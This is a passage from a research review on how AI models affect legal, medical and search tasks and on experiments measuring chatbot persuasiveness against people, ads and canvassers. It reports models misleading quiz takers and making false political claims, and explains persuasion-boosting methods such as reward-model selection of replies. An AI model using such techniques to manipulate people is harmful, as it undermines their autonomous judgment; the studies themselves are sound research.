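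The mixed result on accuracy matters because a polished memo that misstates the law can do a client more harm than a clumsy one that gets it right. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations (invented cases or facts) in total. Work done with Vincent AI contained 3, about the same as the work students did without AI. Looking up sources doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh 2025) found that earlier research tools from two large legal publishers each hallucinated at least 17% of the time, although the industry had advertised this approach as a solution.

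The most direct test of synthesis in law is a randomised trial from April 2026 with about 100 second- and third-year students at the University of Minnesota. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the trial. Students had up to 75 minutes to combine five sources on an unfamiliar subject, restrictions attached to personal property, into one account of a legal rule and its exceptions. They were told not to "merely summarize the sources". One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other worked without AI.

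Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* compared students who used Gemini with students who worked without it. The Gemini group did 50% to 70% better on the first task and finished sooner. Both groups then worked without AI, answering six multiple-choice questions from memory and spending up to an hour applying the legal rule from the first task to a client's problem. The researchers had predicted that using AI at the start would weaken students' understanding, but they found no such effect, and the students who had used Gemini wrote better advice for the client.

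Minnesota Law suggests that early use of AI strengthened the students' independent reasoning. A simpler explanation is that students could consult their own first memo while writing the second, and the Gemini group had better first memos. A better first memo would raise the second score even if the Gemini group understood no more than the other students. A study in which neither group could consult its first memos would show which explanation is right.

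Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini. Weak drafts often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. The researchers see a levelling effect, and Gemini may well have replaced some careful reasoning with blander text. But marks depend partly on luck, and the drafts with the highest marks have usually been lucky, so their average would probably fall even if graders marked them again unchanged. Because nobody revised without AI, the trial can't show how much of the decline Gemini caused.

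The researchers gave students all five sources, so the trial tested only whether AI helps people reconcile evidence and draw a conclusion from it. A scientist reviewing a field also has to find the papers, and the agents tested in *TaxoBench* missed about three-quarters of those that experts had cited. The gains in law may therefore be larger than those a scientist would see in a full literature review.

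### Chatbot or search engine?

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti and colleagues randomly assigned people to research and compare products with either a search tool built on a language model or a traditional search engine. Those with the model finished faster, using fewer but more complex queries. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the model's information was reliable, but they tended to believe that information even when it was wrong.

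A second experiment tried to remedy this by adding coloured highlighting to passages that might be wrong. Participants who saw the highlighting caught substantially more errors and made better decisions. This is encouraging because the highlighting required no training and largely preserved the tool's other advantages, but it depends on the system being able to estimate, at least roughly, when it is likely to be wrong.

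*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) is a UK AI Security Institute study of whether chatbots leave voters better or worse informed. In a survey of 2,499 people after the July 2024 UK election, about a third of chatbot users, or up to 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to research political issues before the vote. In a later trial, 1,147 people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

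Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by similar amounts. The average changes were small, less than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Chatbot users spent 17.9 minutes on their research, and search users spent 19.8. In a follow-up with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or to agree with the user did not detectably change what people learned. Participants in both studies looked things up for themselves, unlike those in debunking conversations, which are designed to correct a particular belief.

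The evidence that chatbots and search work equally well is weaker than the title suggests. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance that a difference between −0.05 and 0.05 on their statistical scale would be negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. They count it as support for their conclusion that this interval covers the whole negligible range, but to show equivalence, the interval would have to fit inside that range. Doing any research at all had an effect of 0.26 on the same scale, so chatbots could still be moderately better or worse than search. The trial does make it unlikely that chatbots of that generation left people much worse informed.

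The results are less favourable for depth of learning. In *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun ran seven experiments in which 10,462 participants learned about a topic from either a model's summaries or ordinary web search. Those who used the summaries tended to develop shallower knowledge. In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated advice the participants then wrote, without knowing how they had done their research. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that the raters found advice based on a model's summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

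Melumad and Yun argue that people learn less deeply from a ready-made summary because it removes the work of finding and combining sources themselves. This is plausible, but the Minnesota students who used Gemini showed no such loss. They had a demanding memo to write and a test to take afterwards. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that pay in Melumad and Yun's experiments didn't depend on the quality of the advice. Participants therefore had little reason to go beyond the summary.

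People may also behave differently when nobody gives them an assignment. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary web use and found that people who used language models each explored more of the web. The study was observational, so it can't show that the models caused the difference.

### When does a model help?

The table lists the trials by task. The years are those of the models, except in the last row, which gives the year of publication.

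| Task | Users | Comparison | Model | Effect of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing symptoms | 1,298 UK adults | Usual sources, mostly web search | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (2024) | Worse at naming conditions, no clear difference in choice of care |
| Business case | Management consultants | No AI | GPT-4 (2023) | 19 pp fewer correct answers |
| Four legal tasks | 60 law students | No AI | GPT-4 (2023) | Much faster, quality slightly and unevenly better |
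| Six legal tasks | 127 law students | No AI | o1-preview, Vincent AI (2024) | Quality up 8% to 28% on four tasks |
| Combining five legal sources | About 100 law students | Same sources, no AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 50% to 70% better, and faster |
| Comparing products | Study participants | Traditional search | Search tool built on a model (2023) | Faster, and as accurate unless the model was wrong |
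| Checking political claims | 1,147 UK adults | Web search | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Mistral (2024) | Similar gain in knowledge, about 9% less time |
| Learning a topic | 10,462 people in seven experiments | Web search | Various (2025) | Shallower knowledge |

Newer models account for only part of this pattern. The medical trial and the o1-preview trial took place within weeks of each other in 2024 but had opposite results.

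The studies differed in what users had to produce. A law student can hand in a memo that the model mostly wrote, so the grade depends directly on the model's own ability. Bean's participants had to choose an answer themselves, often from a list of mostly wrong suggestions. The legal gains may therefore reflect the model's writing more than the students' ability to use it. Grading memos that Gemini wrote alone would show how much the students added.

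Users also do better when they can easily check an answer. The Minnesota students had five sources to check against, but someone with chest pain can't look up the true diagnosis. The consultants could also have checked, but many evidently didn't. Design can make checking more likely, as the coloured warnings in the product searches did. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave some of 206 law students legal complaints in which AI had highlighted passages, and those students finished 30% sooner. Highlighting keeps readers in the original document, where they can see each passage in context.

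Expertise helps users judge an answer, but the trials don't show that only experts should rely on models. Physicians gained little from models that outperformed them, while students gained a lot on a subject they didn't know. The novices in Zhang's study also tended to do better the more they deferred to the models.

The remaining difference between the legal and medical tasks is where the facts are at the start. In the legal synthesis task, everything relevant was in the packet. A patient has to work out which symptoms are worth mentioning, and doctors learn to ask because patients often don't know. Models could ask too, but better questions alone might not be enough. Suppose a model asked everything a doctor would and, as a result, mentioned a relevant condition in 95 cases out of 100. If users still named one only half as often as the model did, they would succeed in about 47 cases, roughly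 level with the control group. To beat a search engine and the NHS website, the model would also have to explain which of its suggestions is most likely and why. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same model but randomly assigning some users a version that interviews them first, some a version that ranks its suggestions, and some a version that does both.

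## Are models more persuasive than people and than campaign material?

Participants in the medical, legal and search trials used the model to get help, whereas participants in persuasion experiments are the people it tries to persuade. Researchers judge the model's persuasiveness by comparing it with human persuaders given the same task or with a real campaign advertisement. A party or charity wondering whether a chatbot could replace its canvassers would want the same comparison.

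Early comparisons mostly found AI and people about equally persuasive. In 2023 Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, which summarises their work, AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing what people intended to do. Most of those experiments used older technology than today's chatbots. In April 2024 Anthropic found no significant difference in persuasiveness between arguments written by Claude 3 Opus, then its best model, and arguments written by people. Each generation of Claude had been more persuasive than the last, so later models seemed likely to overtake people. In OpenAI's tests the same year, GPT-4o was still less persuasive than people.

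Live debates gave a more complicated result. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) paired 900 people with either another participant or GPT-4 for short debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.

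Without personal facts about participants, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human opponent. With them, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in a debate between two people who knew nothing about each other (95% interval 26% to 161%). Excluding ties, GPT-4 with personal facts was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time. The same facts did not make human opponents detectably more persuasive.

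GPT-4 may be more persuasive than the experiment showed. The researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and its human opponents wrote more. Later evidence suggests that such a limit makes a model much less persuasive.

Human persuaders may also do badly in such studies because they have no reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for talking people into a particular answer. In their first experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. The persuader argued for either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random for each question.

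People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Honest advice raised the score to 82.4% when it came from Claude and to 78.0% when it came from a person. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, the score fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a person, so it fell nearly twice as far with Claude. Across both kinds of question, people chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a person.

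Claude led the human persuaders by about 13 percentage points on the first question, but its lead shrank by about a point per question, which would leave roughly four by the tenth. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude was arguing for the wrong answer. People who stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments followed its advice less often afterwards, which didn't happen with human persuaders. Measuring a single conversation may therefore overstate the influence of a model that misleads the same person repeatedly. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the humans from the first experiment, though it was better at misleading people.

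*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared models directly with people, including the two just described. The studies had 17,422 participants and yielded 12 estimates. On average, models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, this difference would be half a point.

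About three-quarters of the variation between the 12 estimates in this average reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Seven of the estimates come from single written messages, five of which were written by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Two estimates measure only how effective people thought a message was. Averaging these with estimates from live conversations tells us little about how persuasive a chatbot from 2026 is.

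To work out what made the difference, Hölbling and colleagues analysed the model, the format and the subject together. Conversations came out about half a standard deviation ahead of single messages. But they estimated six numbers from 12 results, and the same calculation puts GPT-3 ahead of GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They warn that the results may be noise. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, before most of the large experiments with conversational models had appeared.

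### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

In December 2025, Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* with voters from three countries. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that more than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles took part before their national elections in 2025. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates on a 100-point scale, chatted with a model that argued for one of them, and rated the candidates again. They knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers told the model whom each participant preferred and instructed it to be respectful and rely on facts. The American conversations lasted only three rounds of messages, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

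In the US, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by 1.51 points according to Waldron, but by 2.3 points according to a co-author of the study in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

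David Rand, a senior author, told the news agency AFP in an interview that Vanguard published that roughly one person in ten in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the US, changed their answer about how they would vote that day. He added that these were intentions, not actual votes. About a third of the American effect remained a month later.

Lin's team may have found smaller effects in the US because most Americans had firm opinions of Trump and Harris long before the study. Two other results fit this explanation. The largest shift came among about 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, which few voters have settled views about. And the people who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

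Much of the model's effect seemed to come from citing facts. When the researchers stopped it from citing facts and data, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Most of the facts it cited were accurate, but in all three countries chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more false claims. The researchers checked claims with an AI system that they had tested against professional fact-checkers, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the pattern. Rand thinks this is probably because models reproduce their training data, and right-leaning material online tends to be less accurate.

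Lin and colleagues found that the chatbot's effect in their American results was about four times that of advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 elections. That ratio is based on the 3.9-point shift, which implies that the advertisements moved people by about one point. The pro-Trump chatbot was only about 1.5 to 2.5 times as effective as the advertisements.

The advertisements come from other studies with other participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that effects may not carry over from one setting to another. They also question the test without facts, because forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general.

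In August 2025 they ran a more direct comparison of their own. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in which an advocate argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the same proposal with one of four models, and a third group watched an unrelated video. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the advocate's video by 13.5. An earlier test in a similar setting, with an older model, found no significant difference, so models seem to have improved.

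A second comparison, on the minimum wage, failed because the advocate's video displayed as a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead took an estimate from the earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants, which gave 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the chatbots. The resulting comparison has the same weakness as Lin's, though the surveys were nearly identical.

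On immigration, chatbots had about one and a half times the effect of the video, far less than four times. The video itself moved support for a policy by 13.5 percentage points when researchers asked straight away, whereas Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one point. How persuasive a chatbot looks compared with an advertisement depends heavily on the advertisement's topic and how soon researchers measure the effect.

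Chatbots also take more of people's time. The typical chatbot in the August experiment wrote 614 words, which most adults need two to three minutes to read, and participants also had to type replies. The video was probably more effective per minute of attention. A campaign can also show a video to people who would never agree to a conversation.

### Debaters, canvassers and ordinary people

None of this shows whether a model can beat highly skilled persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy and then had a text conversation with a human persuader, a persuasive AI or, in the control group, an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The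 persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade by providing information.

The human persuaders came from four groups. The laypeople were members of an online survey panel. The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 panel members who had competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, where a typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations.

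| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead in pp (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The last two columns add up to AI's effect, which is about 13 points. The debaters achieved a little under two-thirds of that and the laypeople a little over a third. Lack of motivation probably doesn't explain the gap. The debaters chose the ten issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how persuasive they were. The canvassers earned £140 an hour.

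AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was largest among people who initially opposed the position. After talking to AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

An average can hide a few exceptional people, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, four points below AI's average. These estimates are cautious because the method pulls each person's score towards the group average to allow for luck. Debaters had only about 18 conversations each in the first experiment, too few to identify an exceptional persuader with confidence. Without the adjustment for luck, three of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, when chance alone could have produced about 16. Persuaders who could match the model were therefore rare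 in these groups, if there were any.

### Training the people and slowing down the model

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back and spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written next.

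The debaters learned from this. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made 54% more claims that someone could fact-check. But their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped at all. Measured against the AI in the same experiment, their deficit went from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that combines three experiments.)

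In the first experiment, debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. The researchers then made a version of the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

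Length and speed therefore seem to account for most or all of the model's advantage over skilled people, although their effects can't be separated because the experiment changed both at once. The slowed AI's conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters. Multiplying turns by words per message gives about 350 words per conversation for the AI and 280 for the debaters, so the debaters may have been slightly more persuasive per word.

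### Does the number of claims explain the difference?

Hackenburg and colleagues think that length and speed matter because they let a persuader give more information. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims and the slowed AI about 12. The size of the debaters' improvement implies that coaching raised their count from about three to between four and five.

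Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was about as close among the human groups alone as among the AI groups alone. After adjusting for claim density, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasive effect between human and AI persuaders.

Participants' ratings are consistent with this. Slowing the AI took about 12 points each off ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people felt they had learned. Ratings of how understood people felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only six or seven points.

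The evidence does not prove that extra claims cause extra persuasion. The 89% figure is based on 13 group averages, which usually fit a trend more closely than individual conversations do. Nobody randomly varied the number of claims while keeping length and speed the same. The slowed AI also fits the theory poorly, because it made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was only about as persuasive. When the analysis included the slowed AI, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same claim density, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Chen and colleagues found that instructions to argue with information made some models more persuasive and OpenAI's less persuasive, so adding facts may not always work.

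Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Liu and colleagues linked Claude's success to words of total certainty such as "completely", but the AI in the newer experiments used fewer of these than the human persuaders did. People also did no better with a different style. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied less on facts than on stories, shared values or listening, and AI's lead over people in those conversations was 6.0 points.

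If the number of claims does drive persuasion, their truth seems to matter little. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Giving away part of a pound

People can change a stated opinion without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used money. Each of 2,888 participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional canvasser or, in the control group, with an AI about something unrelated. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. The model had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, a method that had worked in the earlier petition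 research.

People who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more. The difference is 14.7 pence, or 14.7% of the bonus (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The model persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the model as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. This ratio is much less certain than the difference between the two effects, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. With the model's effect held at 21.3 pence, the ratio could be anywhere from just under 2 to about 14.

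Linch objects that people were deciding about fractions of a pound and may behave differently with larger sums. The firm, AppcoUK, raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Those donors were also giving away their own money, while the participants had just received theirs from the researchers. The experiment is still better evidence than a survey answer, because people gave up money they could have kept. It shows that the model's advantage can extend to a small, immediate decision, but not whether it extends to a monthly direct debit.

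### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. More than two-thirds of the participants in the first three experiments, 2,782 people, rated the same policy positions a second time. For most of them, the conversation had taken place about ten months earlier.

Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points was statistically significant but much smaller than its original lead. In the donation experiment, people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversation, and whether they had talked to the model, a canvasser or neither no longer made a detectable difference.

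Some of the effect remained even after this long, whereas it should have disappeared if people had only been telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear. However, the researchers had not registered the plan for this survey in advance. AI kept about 14% of its effect and humans about 5%, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that AI's influence fades more slowly.

In studies with shorter follow-ups, more of the effect had lasted. About a third of the American effect in Lin's study remained after a month, as did about half of the effect in the British study of 19 models. A campaign that wanted the full benefit would have to reach voters close to polling day or talk to them repeatedly. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and there is reason to doubt that they always do, since Liu's quiz takers grew warier of a misleading model with each question.

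### What a text chat between strangers leaves out

Typing puts people at an unusual disadvantage. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute. They could speak several times as fast, and in a spoken conversation a model would have to slow down to a pace people can follow. If the model's lead comes from delivering more information, the lead should shrink in speech. Canvassers, whose experience presumably comes mostly from talking, might gain the most. But this is only a prediction, and the researchers cite other work in which video added little to the effect of political messages.

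The human persuaders were also slowed by two rules: they couldn't paste text, and they couldn't type while waiting for a reply. The researchers needed the first rule to keep out AI-written messages. But someone texting voters for a campaign can send a prepared paragraph in seconds, and a canvasser with many of these might close part of the gap without AI. An experiment that allowed prepared text would show how much of the model's lead depends on composing new text quickly.

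Persuaders and participants were also strangers. Much persuasion happens between friends, relatives, or doctors and their patients, where trust may matter more than the number of arguments. As in other persuasion experiments, participants were paid volunteers, who may be easier to persuade than most people. The human persuaders didn't include salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who may be more persuasive than debaters.

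Partly for such reasons, Linch accepts that models beat professionals in these experiments but still places their overall persuasive ability between that of the median person and the median professional. Linch is judging a much wider range of skills, such as building relationships and holding a crowd's attention, and gives more weight to how little AI persuasion is visible in the world than to the experiments. A model could therefore be the best persuader available for a 14-minute text chat and still be mediocre in most of a campaign manager's or diplomat's work.

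Finally, participants in these experiments heard from only one persuader at a time, with no second chatbot arguing back. In an election, a voter who has talked to one party's chatbot may talk to the other party's the next day. If the two are equally persuasive, their effects may largely cancel out, or the later one may have more influence because the earlier one's effect has already begun to fade.

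## What makes a model persuasive, and what happens to accuracy?

The contests with debaters and canvassers suggest that models persuade largely by delivering a lot of information, but they don't show how a campaign or developer could make a model more persuasive. The largest study of that question is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments involved 42,357 people, some of whom were counted more than once in the total of 76,977 participants. UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers randomly varied the model, its instructions, its training and whether it had personal data about the participant. An automated system then checked the models' 466,769 factual claims.

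The table shows how much each change added to a model's effect on opinion, measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Change | Effect before (pp) | Gain (pp) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a fixed 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Second model picks the replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Instructions to supply information | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Ten times more computation in training (projection) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
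| Second model picks the replies (companies' models) | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Personal data about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

To estimate the effect of making all the useful changes at once, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2.

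Conversation produced the largest gain in the table, but some of that gain may come from the extra time and material, since the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and reading 200 words takes about a minute. A month later, GPT-4o's conversations retained 36% to 42% of their effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which was smaller in scale, found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message.

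### Bigger models or better training?

The researchers measured a model's size by the computation used in its initial training, and the largest used over 10,000 times as much as the smallest. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 1.6 points in persuasion (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). The gain was 1.8 points among open models given the same conversational training, but only 0.3 points among the companies' own models, with an interval that included zero. Companies refine their models differently after initial training, which may hide any effect of size.

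GPT-4o shows how much this later training can matter. OpenAI's March 2025 version moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), both of which are probably much larger models. In a direct comparison, it also beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although the two are probably the same size. That gain is larger than the 3.2 points the overall trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

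The researchers also tried two ways of training models to persuade. One was to train open models to imitate more than 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which made no significant difference to how persuasive the models were. For the other, they trained a separate model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

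This method works only if the drafts differ in persuasiveness, which may be why it added 2.3 points to the open models but only 0.6 to the companies' models, whose replies the researchers think are more consistent. If the drafts' persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of 12 will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical draft. A real reward model makes mistakes, so the gain is smaller. If its scores had a correlation of 0.3 with true persuasiveness, the chosen draft would on average be about half a standard deviation better.

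### Who could build a persuasive model?

Llama 3.1 8B, one of the open models, is small enough to run on a laptop. *Levers* reports that the reward model raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), lead author Kobi Hackenburg concludes that fine-tuning can make "very small, widely-available models" as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. A company that makes its own model refuse to argue for a cause can't impose that restriction on an open model running on someone else's computer.

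Building such a system is harder than Hackenburg's summary implies. Training the small model on successful conversations, the usual meaning of fine-tuning, did not help. The gain came from the reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. An open model might also be able to do the scoring, but the experiment doesn't show how well. The small model also matched only an older version of GPT-4o, and the March 2025 version was almost 3 points ahead.

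The main obstacle to training a persuasive model is probably data. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations would take more than 8,000 hours of participants' time. At £12 an hour, roughly what participants earned in the contests with debaters, that would cost about £100,000, which a political party or government could afford but most individuals could not. Hackenburg and colleagues withhold most of their transcripts from those contests, partly because someone could use conversations labelled with their effects to train a persuasive model.

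Nobody needs to go to this trouble for ordinary political arguments. In the two experiments by Chen and colleagues, the companies' models argued for the side they were given in all but one conversation. In the *Levers* experiments, instructing a model to supply information increased persuasiveness as much as the reward model did for open models. An open model would be more useful to someone whose cause the companies' models refuse to support.

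### Does supplying information always help?

*Levers* compared eight sets of instructions, including a basic version that just told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than the basic version did, and the next best strategy added 1.4 points. Two well-known techniques did worse than the basic version: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before presenting arguments.

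The strategies that produced more fact-checkable claims were generally more persuasive, with each extra claim worth about 0.3 points. Later claims may add less, since an AI that Hackenburg's team slowed to human speed made about 25 fewer claims and lost 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim. More claims may persuade because each one strengthens the case a little, because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, or because a long list makes a case look strong whatever it contains. If the last explanation is right, worthless claims would work as well as good ones.

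Chen and colleagues gave newer models the same information instructions and found no overall benefit. GPT-5 raised support for its assigned position by 20.4 percentage points with plain instructions but only 11.0 with the information instructions. GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in their earlier experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7, so GPT-5's drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each did about 3 points better with the information instructions, and Gemini 3 did about 2 points worse, but these smaller differences are uncertain.

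To find out why, they had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no association with opinion change. Urging people to take action had the strongest positive association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often when it had plain instructions. But a model may urge action because the person already seems convinced, so we can't tell from the ratings what caused the change. Perhaps information does persuade, but telling a model to focus on it can keep the model from doing something it does better.

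Information also seems to matter less when the aim is to get people to act. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, all eight strategies increased signing, but using information about the issue to argue for the petition increased it least, by 16.2 percentage points. Getting people to plan how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies by 23.7. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already supported it. A campaign trying to win over opponents therefore has more reason to rely on information than one trying to mobilise its supporters.

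### Why studies of personal data disagree

In *Levers*, personal data added 0.4 points (95% interval 0.2 to 0.6), about as much as one or two extra claims. *Levers* tested three ways of using the data: putting the participant's opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, training models on conversations that included nine more facts such as age and party, and giving the same data to the reward model. None added more than one point.

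The debates run by Salvi and colleagues seemed to show a much larger benefit, but their main result compares GPT-4 with personal facts to a human opponent without them, so it combines the effect of the facts with the difference between GPT-4 and a person. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates their effect. The original paper reported a significant difference in this comparison (p = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (2026) attributes that result to a calculation error. The facts raised the odds of greater agreement by an estimated 48.7% (interval −2.9% to 127.6%, p = 0.07). With 900 participants spread over 12 conditions, the study was too small to distinguish a negligible benefit from a doubling of the odds, so it doesn't contradict *Levers*.

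Other studies get different results because they compare tailored messages with different things. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that people found messages that matched their politics more persuasive. They were also willing to give more money to politicians who used such messages, about $2 more out of $100 for each standard deviation in how liberal they were. The study compares a liberal message with a conservative one, so part of the difference may come from people disliking the message that didn't match their politics. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) also included a generic appeal for donations. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than the generic one in both of its studies, but correctly tailored appeals did better than the generic one in only one study.

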